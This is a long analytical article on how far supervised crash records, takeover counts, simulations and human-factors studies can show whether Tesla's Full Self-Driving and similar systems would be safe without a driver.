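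These weaknesses matter because Tesla also showed its self-published statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, as Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes. Reuters asked eleven independent traffic-safety researchers to examine the method, and ten concluded that the material was misleading marketing, as New Mobility News' *Reuters* (2026) reports. In its slides, Tesla claimed that FSD travels more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver.

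In June 2026, Carscoops reported that two US senators had asked for proof of the still larger claim that FSD is ten times safer than a human. Tesla's best data, when the comparison is with similar Teslas on similar roads, support a factor of about two rather than ten. That factor is for the car and its driver together, before any adjustment for easier miles.

### Crashes that Tesla may not count

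Several of Koopman's other objections concern crashes that may be missing from the FSD total. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the software disengages, or the driver takes over, just before the collision. Federal crash-reporting rules use a 30-second window. Koopman argues that a surprised driver can take much longer than five seconds to respond, so the shorter window leaves out some crashes to which FSD contributed. Tesla kept the five-second rule in its submission to RDW.

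A 30-second window would have its own faults, such as counting a crash in which a driver switched FSD off at the entrance to a car park and hit a pillar 20 seconds later. The best solution would be to publish the counts for both windows, which would show how much the choice matters.

Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it never received data, because the impact destroyed the equipment that would have sent it. The worst crashes are therefore the most likely to be missing from Tesla's data. The submission has no information on how many crashes are missing for this reason. It also has no separate figures for deaths or injuries, although federal rules require Tesla to report both to NHTSA.

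Missing crashes are unlikely to account for the whole difference between FSD and manual driving. Tesla would have to have missed about 370 major collisions with FSD, almost as many as it counted, for the two rates to be equal on the same types of road. Lost telemetry should also remove crashes from the manual total, so it would exaggerate FSD's advantage only if it happened more often with FSD. The true advantage could still be noticeably smaller than the reported one. Missing crashes distort the comparison with the US average more, because that average is based on police reports, which don't depend on Tesla's telemetry.

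Outsiders cannot check any of this crash by crash. According to Koopman, Tesla redacts relevant parts of its crash reports to NHTSA more heavily than any other company does. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons that Tesla redacted. Nobody outside the company and the regulator can therefore tell whether the software stopped the cars, which one would most want to know before letting such cars drive alone.

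### Insurance records and federal investigations

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on Tesla's telemetry. Koopman reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, regards features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features. He also calls Tesla's record for injury and medical claims in IIHS data "lackluster".

Insurers group losses by make and model, so their figures cover every mile a car drives, with or without FSD. In Tesla's 2025 data, FSD on Hardware 4 cars accounted for about 7% of the North American miles in the comparison. If it halved the crash rate on those miles, the rate for the whole fleet would fall by less than 4%, and differences in drivers or repair costs could easily hide a change that small. The insurance data therefore cast doubt on any claim that Teslas are exceptionally safe overall, but they neither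 confirm nor refute the benefit Tesla reports for FSD.

When Koopman wrote in November 2025, NHTSA was investigating FSD's safety in about 2.9 million vehicles. It was also investigating whether Tesla reports its crashes properly. Koopman mentions a lawsuit, the Benavides case, in which Tesla denied having a severe crash report that the car had sent. He considers any claim based on Tesla's crash counts suspect until NHTSA finishes its investigation of Tesla's crash reporting.

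The first investigation could matter even if the counts are right. American regulators can demand a recall over a specific dangerous behavior regardless of a vehicle's overall crash rate, and FSD has already had one such recall. A defect may appear in very few crashes because drivers usually correct it, but an investigator who studies the behavior itself can still find it.

### What the Dutch regulator decided

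RDW approved FSD (Supervised) on April 10, 2026, for use only in the Netherlands. The driver remains responsible at all times. Electrek (2026) reports that the test program included more than 1.6 million kilometers on European roads, 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 scenarios on test tracks.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after a parliamentary debate, describes a comparison between test cars that had driven in Europe with the system and recent Teslas without it. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own over 3,000 hours. The explanation does not mention the North American data, although the approval is sometimes treated as a verdict on Tesla's American collision figures. In an earlier statement, RDW stressed that the American and European versions of FSD are "NOT comparable".

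Tesla reports about one million test miles in Europe with no collision due to FSD's performance. That is too few miles to establish a low rate of major collisions by themselves. By the rule of three, a million miles without a crash is compatible with a rate of up to 3 crashes per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in Europe have about 0.28 major collisions per million miles, so a fleet with ten times that rate could have produced the same record.

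Tesla therefore also supplied data on more frequent events, such as automatic emergency braking. On European highways, its test cars had 8 activations per million miles, against 113 for customers driving manually. On local roads, the test cars had slightly more than the customers, 683 against 654, though the test cars' rate is based on 37 events. The test cars had trained Tesla operators at the wheel instead of ordinary owners, and an operator who brakes early can prevent an emergency activation as well as a crash.

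RDW concluded that the system is "at least as safe as" other driver assistance systems, citing continuous, strict monitoring of the driver. Its earlier statement had called the system "safer". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wrote to RDW within a week of the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) raised concerns about hands-off driving and maneuvers the system starts by itself, and questioned RDW's statement that correct use of the system benefits road safety.

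RDW has shared little of the evidence, citing the law that protects manufacturers' confidential information. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* attributes the secrecy partly to Tesla. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that emails obtained by Reuters also show Tesla pressing RDW to scale back its review and objecting to a €365,000 bill. Outsiders have to take much of RDW's conclusion on trust, though none of this shows that it was wrong.

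Since the approval, Tesla has been able to report on European customers instead of test drivers. By late August, FSD was available in five countries. Reuters reports that Tesla counted 12 collisions there with FSD and 627 in manually driven cars. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the distances as 102 million kilometers with FSD and 1.3 billion without. Tesla calculates that manually driven cars crashed 4.1 times as often per kilometer as cars using FSD.

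The road mix inflates this ratio too. FSD covered 64% of its distance on highways, compared with 45% for manual driving. Weighting FSD's highway and non-highway collision rates by the manual fleet's road mix reduces the advantage from 4.1 to about 3.1 times. Because there were only 12 collisions, the true figure could plausibly be less than two or more than five. This result favors FSD, as the American one does, but neither comparison measures differences in weather, traffic and drivers.

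The European software has also changed since Tesla collected those figures. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 member states with 65% of the population. In July, France rejected the system in its existing form. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on December 15 on the system, which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving".

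### What a comparison with manual driving can show

Suppose Tesla ran the randomized experiment, counted every crash and still found that FSD halves the rate of major collisions. This would show that owners are safer supervising FSD than driving manually, but not how the software drives alone.

In its submission to RDW, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers and describes the system as technology meant "to augment, rather than replace, human oversight".

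Even a small contribution from that oversight would change the conclusion about a driverless car. On the roads where people used FSD, manual driving would have produced about 0.39 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.20 for FSD with a supervisor, a difference of 0.19. The unsupervised rate is U = S − t + cf, so the software alone would do worse than manual driving if supervisors prevented at least 0.2 more major collisions per million miles than they caused.

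That is one every five million miles, so an owner who drove 13,000 miles a year with FSD would need to prevent one major collision in about 400 years. Hardly any owner would notice this effect, and Tesla's collision tables would not show it.

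## What supervisors' interventions reveal about the system alone

A crash that the driver prevents doesn't appear in a collision table, but the car can record the takeover. Takeovers are also far more common than crashes. An owner who prevents major collisions at a rate of one every 400 years may still correct the software several times a week. A record of those corrections contains the information missing from crash counts, provided someone can tell which corrections mattered.

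### Why a count of takeovers is ambiguous

An intervention is any act by which a supervisor overrides or corrects the system. A disengagement occurs when an intervention switches off automated driving, or when the system switches it off itself because of a fault.

Suppose an owner takes over from the driving software three times in one week. On Monday the software turns across the path of a van, and the owner brakes just in time. On Wednesday it drifts into an empty bus lane, where the worst outcome would have been a fine, and the owner steers back out. On Friday the owner brakes because a lorry ahead looks threatening, although the software had already begun to slow down. On Saturday night the software goes through a red light at a deserted junction while the owner is looking at the radio. The log contains three interventions, only one of which prevented a crash, and it omits the red light,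 which may be the second most serious failure of the week.

Let *I* be the number of interventions per million miles and *q* the share of them that prevented a crash. The rate of averted crashes, which is the term *cf* in the equation for the unsupervised crash rate, is then:

cf = qI

A fleet whose drivers take over every 100 miles has 10,000 interventions per million miles. If one in 10,000 prevented a crash, the drivers averted one crash per million miles, but if one in 100 did, they averted 100. Counting interventions gives their rate, *I*, quite precisely but gives no information about *q*, the share that prevented a crash.

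The number of interventions also depends on how the supervisors behave. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt will record many interventions, most of them needless. If it tells them to wait longer, the number will fall even though the software is the same, and the risk of a crash will rise. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that the software is better, or that supervisors are waiting longer or paying less attention.

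In its European submission, Tesla cites improving disengagement rates as one sign that FSD is becoming safer. For those rates, it refers the reader to a study of driver fatigue that contains no disengagement rates. Tesla does give a detailed count of interventions for a smaller set of tests.

### Tesla's test routes in six European cities

Between June and November 2025, Tesla's trained drivers repeatedly drove one fixed route with FSD in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. The routes are about 28 to 57 kilometers long, and Tesla chose them because they include many difficult places, such as multi-lane roundabouts, tram crossings and narrow roads on dikes. Tesla had not trained FSD on any of the routes.

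Tesla treats each encounter with a junction, crossing, traffic light or similar feature as a separate test item. FSD passes if it handles the item safely and legally without a disengagement. It fails if the driver disengages it because taking over seems necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. This excludes takeovers for convenience, which makes the count more useful than a total of all disengagements.

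| Type of test item | Tests | Failed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 73,230 | 572 | 0.8% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Bus lanes to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 7.1% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

Tesla summarizes these results as a pass rate above 99%, but each run contains about 380 items, so FSD failed nearly four per run on average. The 611 runs covered about 22,900 kilometers, calculated by multiplying the length of each route by the number of times Tesla drove it. FSD therefore failed an average of one item every 10 kilometers, or roughly every 20 minutes of driving.

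There may have been fewer disengagements than failed items. A driver who takes over while FSD is turning left at a traffic light could cause it to fail a junction, a traffic light and a pedestrian crossing at once. Tesla does not explain how it counts such cases. If all the other failures coincided with the 846 at traffic lights, there would have been one disengagement every 27 kilometers. But Tesla counted only disengagements within its predefined items, so any that happened between them are missing.

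The failures also seem to cluster. One group of daytime runs accounts for 58 of the 95 failures in bus lanes, which suggests FSD kept making the same mistake in the same few places. Tesla calculated its confidence intervals as if all 233,021 tests were independent, although the cars passed the same junctions up to 184 times. Clustering may help Tesla, because a driverless service could avoid a few known trouble spots. It also means the tests cover much less variety than their number implies.

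Tesla reports that none of the events on these routes was safety-critical. Its tables don't separate disengagements for safety from those that prevented a traffic violation, so outsiders can't check this claim. Many of the failures may well have been minor, since stopping in the wrong place at a stop sign or straying into an empty bus lane usually doesn't lead to a collision.

Even if Tesla's classification is right, 2,267 harmless failures are too few to show that the software could drive alone. By the rule of three, the true share of harmful failures could still be as high as about one in 750. These routes had about 159,000 failed items per million miles. If drivers on ordinary roads needed to step in a hundred times less often, there would still be about 1,590 takeovers per million miles. European owners driving by hand have about 0.28 major collisions per million miles, and supervisors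 would avert at least that many if only one takeover in 5,700 prevented one. That share is well below the one in 750 that the results can't rule out.

### A million test miles without a collision

The route tests were part of the European program, which recorded no collision due to FSD's performance in 993,940 test miles. Zero collisions over that distance is weak evidence of safety, because Tesla's employees also had none in the 1,953,566 miles they drove by hand in the same program to collect examples of good driving for training.

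Ordinary owners driving manually might have done as well over the FSD test miles. Tesla reports rates of major and minor collisions for European customers driving manually. At those rates, adjusted for the mix of roads, they would be expected to have about one collision over the same distance, with about a 35% chance of having none.

Tesla trains these employees to use the system with as little human input as possible. It argues that, because of this, measurements such as the number of emergency braking events show FSD's "true performance" on European roads. The training helps, since drivers who rarely touch the controls hide less of what the software does. But such a driver would still step in before a likely collision, and on the city routes Tesla's trained drivers repeatedly found it necessary to disengage.

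### Replaying interventions in software

To estimate *q*, an analyst has to work out what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had done nothing. Waymo published such an analysis in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

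Their method, counterfactual simulation, has five steps:

1. The simulator takes the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, along with what its sensors recorded.
2. It runs the driving software on those inputs and calculates the path that the car would have followed over the next few seconds.
3. It checks whether that path overlaps at any moment with the recorded path of another road user. If there is no overlap, the analysis ends with no contact.
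4. If there is an overlap, a model of human behavior replaces the other road user's recorded path, because that person might have braked or swerved in response to what the car was doing.
5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how severe the impact would have been from its speed, its angle and what the car hit.

The fourth step avoids many false alarms. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind follows its recorded path, the simulator will show a rear-end collision, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

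Waymo ran each replay with the software version that was in the car at the time. Engineers had since used the same incidents to improve the software, so they would not have been a fair test of the newest version.

In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. Since 27 did lead to contact, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or more than one every 230 miles. Waymo counts every switch out of automated mode, including routine ones, so treating each as a near-crash would have exaggerated the danger about a thousandfold.

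Those 27 still make a large difference to the estimated safety of the software. With an operator on board, Waymo's cars touched another vehicle or person 19 times. Without the operators' interventions, that number would have been 46, according to the simulations. The rate would have risen from 3.1 to 7.5 contacts per million miles, or about 2.4 times the supervised rate. Most of these contacts were trivial, and some were as minor as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

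The difference is larger for more serious collisions. Seven of the 46 contacts were severe enough to fire an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those seven were simulated. Counting only the actual crashes would therefore have missed most of the airbag-level collisions that the analysis attributes to the software driving alone. With so few events, the ratio of simulated to actual collisions is very uncertain, and Schwall and colleagues caution that 6.1 million miles are not enough to estimate the rate of severe injuries.

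Waymo emphasizes that another road user broke a rule or made a mistake in nearly all of the contacts, including the most severe ones. In one simulation, a driver turned left across the path of the Waymo car, which had the right of way but braked too late to avoid a collision. On the road, an attentive operator had avoided that collision. Fault matters less for predicting crashes than for liability. Schwall and colleagues add that their operators were carefully selected and free to concentrate on watching, so they probably avoid collisions better than people who are busy driving.

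### What the simulation assumes about other people

Any result of this kind depends on the model of how other people would have reacted. Waymo based its model on how drivers respond to unexpected events, calibrated it with recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and used separate versions for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. For a given situation, the model always produces the same reaction after the same delay.

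One real driver brakes within a second, while another is reading a message and doesn't brake at all, so the simulation can report a collision that an alert driver would have avoided or miss one that a distracted driver would have caused. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both errors and suggest giving each event a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. A takeover with a 5% chance of having prevented a crash would then add 0.05 to the total, whereas a simulation with a single fixed reaction might count it as zero. Over thousands of takeovers, these small probabilities could add up to many crashes.

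Analysts sometimes have to assume what a particular person would have done. Late one night, a car came towards a Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road, and the operator took over. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stops in its lane and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. This assumes the other driver would have carried straight on, which Waymo inferred from the driver's apparent fatigue or impairment. The assumption is sensible, but nobody can verify it.

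Some parts of the simulation are easier to check. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo compares simulated maneuvers with the same maneuvers on a closed course, for example to confirm that a real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. These tests validate the model of the car but not the model of other people. Waymo does not consider either simulation or actual driving sufficient on its own to decide whether a system is ready.

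The most direct check is to remove the operators and compare the number of contacts with the prediction. The 2020 paper contains a very small test of this kind. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, 65,000 driverless miles should produce about 0.5 contacts, and there was one, when another car rear-ended a Waymo vehicle. This result is consistent with the prediction, but also with a rate several times higher. Waymo's much longer driverless record since then is better evidence of how its cars perform alone, although the software has changed too much for that record to be a clean test of the 2019 simulations.

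Counterfactual simulation also misses failures that the supervisor did not notice, such as the software running a red light, because it starts from a takeover. A better model of human behavior would not fix this. To find such failures, a company has to search the miles on which the supervisor did not take over.

This method would supply the number missing from Tesla's collision tables for its customer fleet. An analyst could replay a random sample of takeovers in simulation and multiply the share that ended in a crash by the total number of takeovers. The sample would have to be large because that share is probably tiny, but a fleet that drives tens of millions of miles a day produces plenty of takeovers. Publishing the method and results would also let outsiders test how much the estimate changes under different assumptions about other drivers.

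### Software that plans without steering

Companies can also compare software with human drivers without letting the software control the car. In shadow mode, a person drives while the software runs in the background and uses the camera images to compute what it would do. The car records moments when their actions would differ, such as when the person brakes for a cyclist and the software would have kept going.

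Shadow mode puts nobody at risk from the new software, and it works on every mile. The software can keep planning through a storm that would lead owners to switch FSD off, so engineers can see how it handles conditions the supervised record leaves out.

The main limitation of shadow mode is that the software's plans don't affect where the car goes. For example, the software might steer slightly too far to the left, enough to move the car ten centimeters off course every second. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the software starts each new plan from there. The log shows many ten-centimeter disagreements that look harmless. If the software were steering, the errors would accumulate unless it corrected them, and after ten seconds the car would be a meter off course. The software might then see the road from an angle that was rare in its training and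 make a worse mistake.

Other road users also react to the human supervisor. If the supervisor takes over and edges forward at a junction, an oncoming driver may give way. The software would have waited, and the log can't show whether it would have found a gap later or kept waiting until the driver behind lost patience.

When the software and the human driver disagree in shadow mode, the human may be the one who is wrong, and often both plans are safe. To find out, an analyst has to simulate what would have followed, with the same assumptions about other people as in a replay of a takeover. The replay at least starts with the software in control, from a position that its own driving produced. Shadow mode is good for finding situations that deserve a closer look, but its disagreement rate is a poor estimate of how often the car would crash.

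### California's disengagement reports

Beginning in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The last annual release covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

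The reports gave both miles and disengagements, so anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement. The DMV states that it did not design the reports for such comparisons. Such a ranking would favor companies that test on easy roads. It would also reward companies whose drivers are slow to intervene, which is a bad incentive when testing an unfinished car in traffic.

The California DMV has now abandoned disengagement reports as a measure. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies had also complained about the work of reporting events unrelated to safety.

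The rules the state adopted in April 2026 instead require companies to report takeovers in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, including one that only degrades its performance. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report all such failures, even if a simulated replay like Waymo's predicts that no harm would have followed.

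The new measure removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove some of the most informative events. Suppose every component is working, but the software misjudges the speed of an oncoming car and the safety driver brakes. The company then has to decide whether a bad decision by working software counts as a malfunction. If it decides that it doesn't, the takeover may never appear in the reports, even though this is the kind of event that would become a crash without a safety driver.

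Companies must also report hard braking by the automated system. The rule applies on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, when the car slows by at least 3 meters per second while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more. Companies must name the object the system identified as the reason for braking, or state that it identified none. This measure doesn't depend on a safety driver's judgment, and it can reveal unnecessary braking but not failures to brake when needed.

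California's rules for reporting takeovers cover only systems at Level 3 and above, so they don't apply to the world's largest supervised fleet, the cars that Tesla's customers drive with FSD (Supervised).

### Fifty thousand miles before the driver leaves

California also requires a minimum amount of supervised testing. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. For most vehicles, it must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage.

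| Vehicle or application | Autonomous miles with a safety driver |
|---|---|
| Most vehicles, before driverless testing | 50,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles (up to 25 mph), before driverless testing | 10,000 |
| Heavy-duty trucks, before driverless testing | 500,000 |
| Most vehicles, to change an existing driverless testing permit | 25,000 |

The company must drive these miles throughout the operating domain where it wants to test without a driver, though a company testing trucks may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states. The 25,000-mile requirement applies when a company wants, for example, to enter a new area, use a new type of road or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. California thus requires more supervised testing when conditions change, but the required distance does not depend on the size of the change.

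A company must first drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and only miles in a vehicle that it is testing as autonomous under a permit count. Even ten billion miles driven by Tesla's customers with FSD would therefore not meet the requirement. In May, those customers were driving 29 million miles a day, or 50,000 miles about every two and a half minutes.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no other state requires a fixed number of test miles for a permit. It contrasts California's figure with the hundreds of millions of miles it can take to demonstrate safety statistically. A federal bill that was before Congress in May would stop states from restricting driverless vehicles whose makers have developed a safety case.

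Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would provide almost no evidence of a low crash rate. By the rule of three, the car could still crash up to 60 times per million miles. Interventions provide more data. At the rates that Waymo recorded in Phoenix, 50,000 miles would produce more than 200 disengagements, but there would be only about a one-in-five chance that even one of them had prevented a contact.

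Besides mileage, the DMV requires companies to submit records of system failures, collisions and hard braking, and to describe their safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Each application includes so few miles that most of the assurance has to come from the safety case, and the supervised test is mainly useful for exposing a system that is plainly not ready.

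## How reliably people supervise a driving system

A supervised crash record understates the software's failures by an amount that depends mainly on the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of potential crashes from those failures that supervisors prevent. Good supervision therefore protects people on the road today, but it makes supervised mileage weaker evidence about the safety of a driverless car.

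### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested volunteers with a blank clock face whose hand moved one step every second. Twelve times each half-hour, the hand jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. In the results he published in 1948, volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

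Drivers have good reason to trust a car that usually drives well, but that trust can make them monitor it less carefully. Researchers call this automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two flying tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they caught about 82%. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so competing tasks mattered as well as trust.

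Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave operators the tasks they could not automate. Operators lose skill because they no longer get practice on the easy work, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

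Bainbridge's argument suggests that *c* will be lowest when the software fails in situations that are also hard for people, such as a fast merge in heavy rain. It applies less well to mistakes that any attentive driver would recognize. For example, software can handle a complicated roundabout and then drive through a red light, and an attentive driver needs no special skill to brake.

### When the car gives no warning

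Software that misjudges a situation usually can't detect its error, so it can't alert the driver. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this kind of silent failure on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). After people had supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

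Many drivers still expected the car to deal with the obstacle, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. A camera that tracks where drivers are looking can't detect whether they think they need to act.

This result implies a catch rate of 72% for one staged failure. Drivers might do better in traffic, because people on a test track may trust the researchers to keep them safe, and a garbage bag is not very frightening. But they might do worse after months of uneventful driving than after half an hour.

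In a simulator study published in 2020, Callum Mole and colleagues made automated steering go wrong by different amounts without warning. How quickly drivers responded depended on how severe the failure was and whether they were also doing another mental task. NASA psychologist Stephen Casner says in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* that a driver has "one second" when something appears in front of the car.

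Engineers sometimes have to estimate how often supervisors miss a system's failures. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) assumes that they miss 40%, rounded up from earlier research in which drivers failed to take over about 37% of the time. For comparison, a standard risk calculation for one type of automated aircraft approach assumes that pilots miss 25%.

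If the software alone is as safe as a human driver and supervisors catch 60% of its failures, the two together crash 2.5 times less often than a person driving alone. Reid and colleagues point out that this is close to the advantage Tesla then claimed for Autopilot over its cars without safety features. The match doesn't confirm their assumptions, because software four times worse than a human driver would give the same result if supervisors caught 90% of its failures, and so would software forty times worse if they caught 99%.

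Waymo's simulations of its Phoenix test drives come closer to measuring a catch rate. Operators averted 27 contacts, according to the simulations, while another 19 happened. The catch rate was therefore between 59%, if operators could have prevented all 19, and 100%, if they could have prevented none. Narrowing that range would require judging whether an operator could have prevented each of the 19, and the result would still leave out failures that ended harmlessly by luck.

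### A month with partial automation

Short experiments can't show how drivers behave once the novelty wears off. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. Analysts watched video of highway driving and recorded when drivers were doing something else with their hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

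The drivers fell into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

*Share of highway driving time spent on such distractions*

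Groups A and B began by paying more attention with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, the time they spent distracted while using it had more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Its members drove far more than the others, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits, so the software updates may explain little of the difference.

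The amounts of driving are small. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Some drivers may also have switched the system on because they wanted to eat, so automation may not have caused all the distraction. But the direction of the results is fairly consistent, and group C's figures come from almost 26 hours with the system on.

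A second IIHS study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), shows how drivers adapt to being monitored. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot, which at that time checked attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. The car issued 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

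Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. The share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel around the initial reminders rose by 33 percentage points. Someone who saw only the escalated warnings would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

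The reminders could also overstate inattention, since about half of them came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

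One of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out for ignoring warnings. Differences like this greatly affect an average catch rate. If 95% of drivers caught 99% of failures and the other 5% caught only half, the average would be about 96.6%, and that 5% would account for 72% of the missed failures. A study of a few dozen volunteers could easily include none of these less reliable drivers, or several.

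However, an earlier IIHS study suggested that Level 2 systems can make drivers more aware of their surroundings (reported in Loveday, 2021, *IIHS*). This is plausible for drivers who use the freed attention to look further ahead. The Volvo drivers in groups A and B were also less distracted with the system on at the start of their month.

### MIT's Autopilot drivers

The best-known evidence that drivers supervise well is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla owners over 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them driven by Autopilot. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 of them as "tricky situations". According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of these situations and reacted promptly in another 4.5%, and nobody reacted late or missed the danger. The MIT team concluded that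 these drivers had kept their "functional vigilance".

The study examined only cases that began with a disengagement, so it was poorly suited to finding failures that drivers missed. The car initiated only 0.5% of the disengagements, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, and drivers initiated nearly all the rest. The sample therefore consists mostly of moments when the driver was paying enough attention to take over. If Autopilot drifted towards a barrier and then corrected itself while the driver read a message, there was no disengagement, so the study didn't include it.

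The large share of early takeovers is also ambiguous. Switching Autopilot off before a construction zone is sensible, but then nobody learns whether Autopilot would have failed there. The roughly 390 prompt reactions are a better test. Even if they were a fair sample, no misses in 390 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.8%, or a catch rate *c* of at least about 99.2%. At that rate, more than 99% of Autopilot's dangerous failures would be missing from its supervised record.

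Crash investigations have the opposite selection bias, since a fatal crash usually reaches an investigator because the driver did not prevent it. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), Ian Reagan notes that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation the institute had seen. Neither these cases nor a collection of successful takeovers can show what share of the system's errors drivers catch.

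A later study of where drivers look, also based on MIT's data, was less favorable. Input reports that it covered 290 driver-initiated disengagements, and Electrek reports that it found a noticeable drop in attention while Autopilot was on. The two findings are compatible, since a driver can look away more often and still take over in time on most of the occasions when it matters.

### Tesla's monitoring figures

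FSD (Supervised) now monitors drivers with a cabin camera, so they can no longer pass its attention check just by nudging the wheel, as they could with Autopilot a few years ago. In its submission to European regulators, Tesla reports on 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between October and December 2025. In about 2.5% of them, the monitor had warned the driver during the seven seconds before the lane change. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers are highly attentive.

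The monitor issues a warning only after it detects inattention, so drivers can miss things without being warned. The track experiment also showed that drivers can look at a hazard without acting. Even a 2.5% miss rate can hide a large difference between supervised and driverless crash rates. If warned drivers missed every failure, all other drivers caught every one, and failures were equally likely in both cases, the catch rate would be 97.5%. In the illustrative fleet with 0.2 crashes per million miles, half of them unavoidable, the software alone would then crash 4.1 times per million miles, about twenty times the supervised rate.

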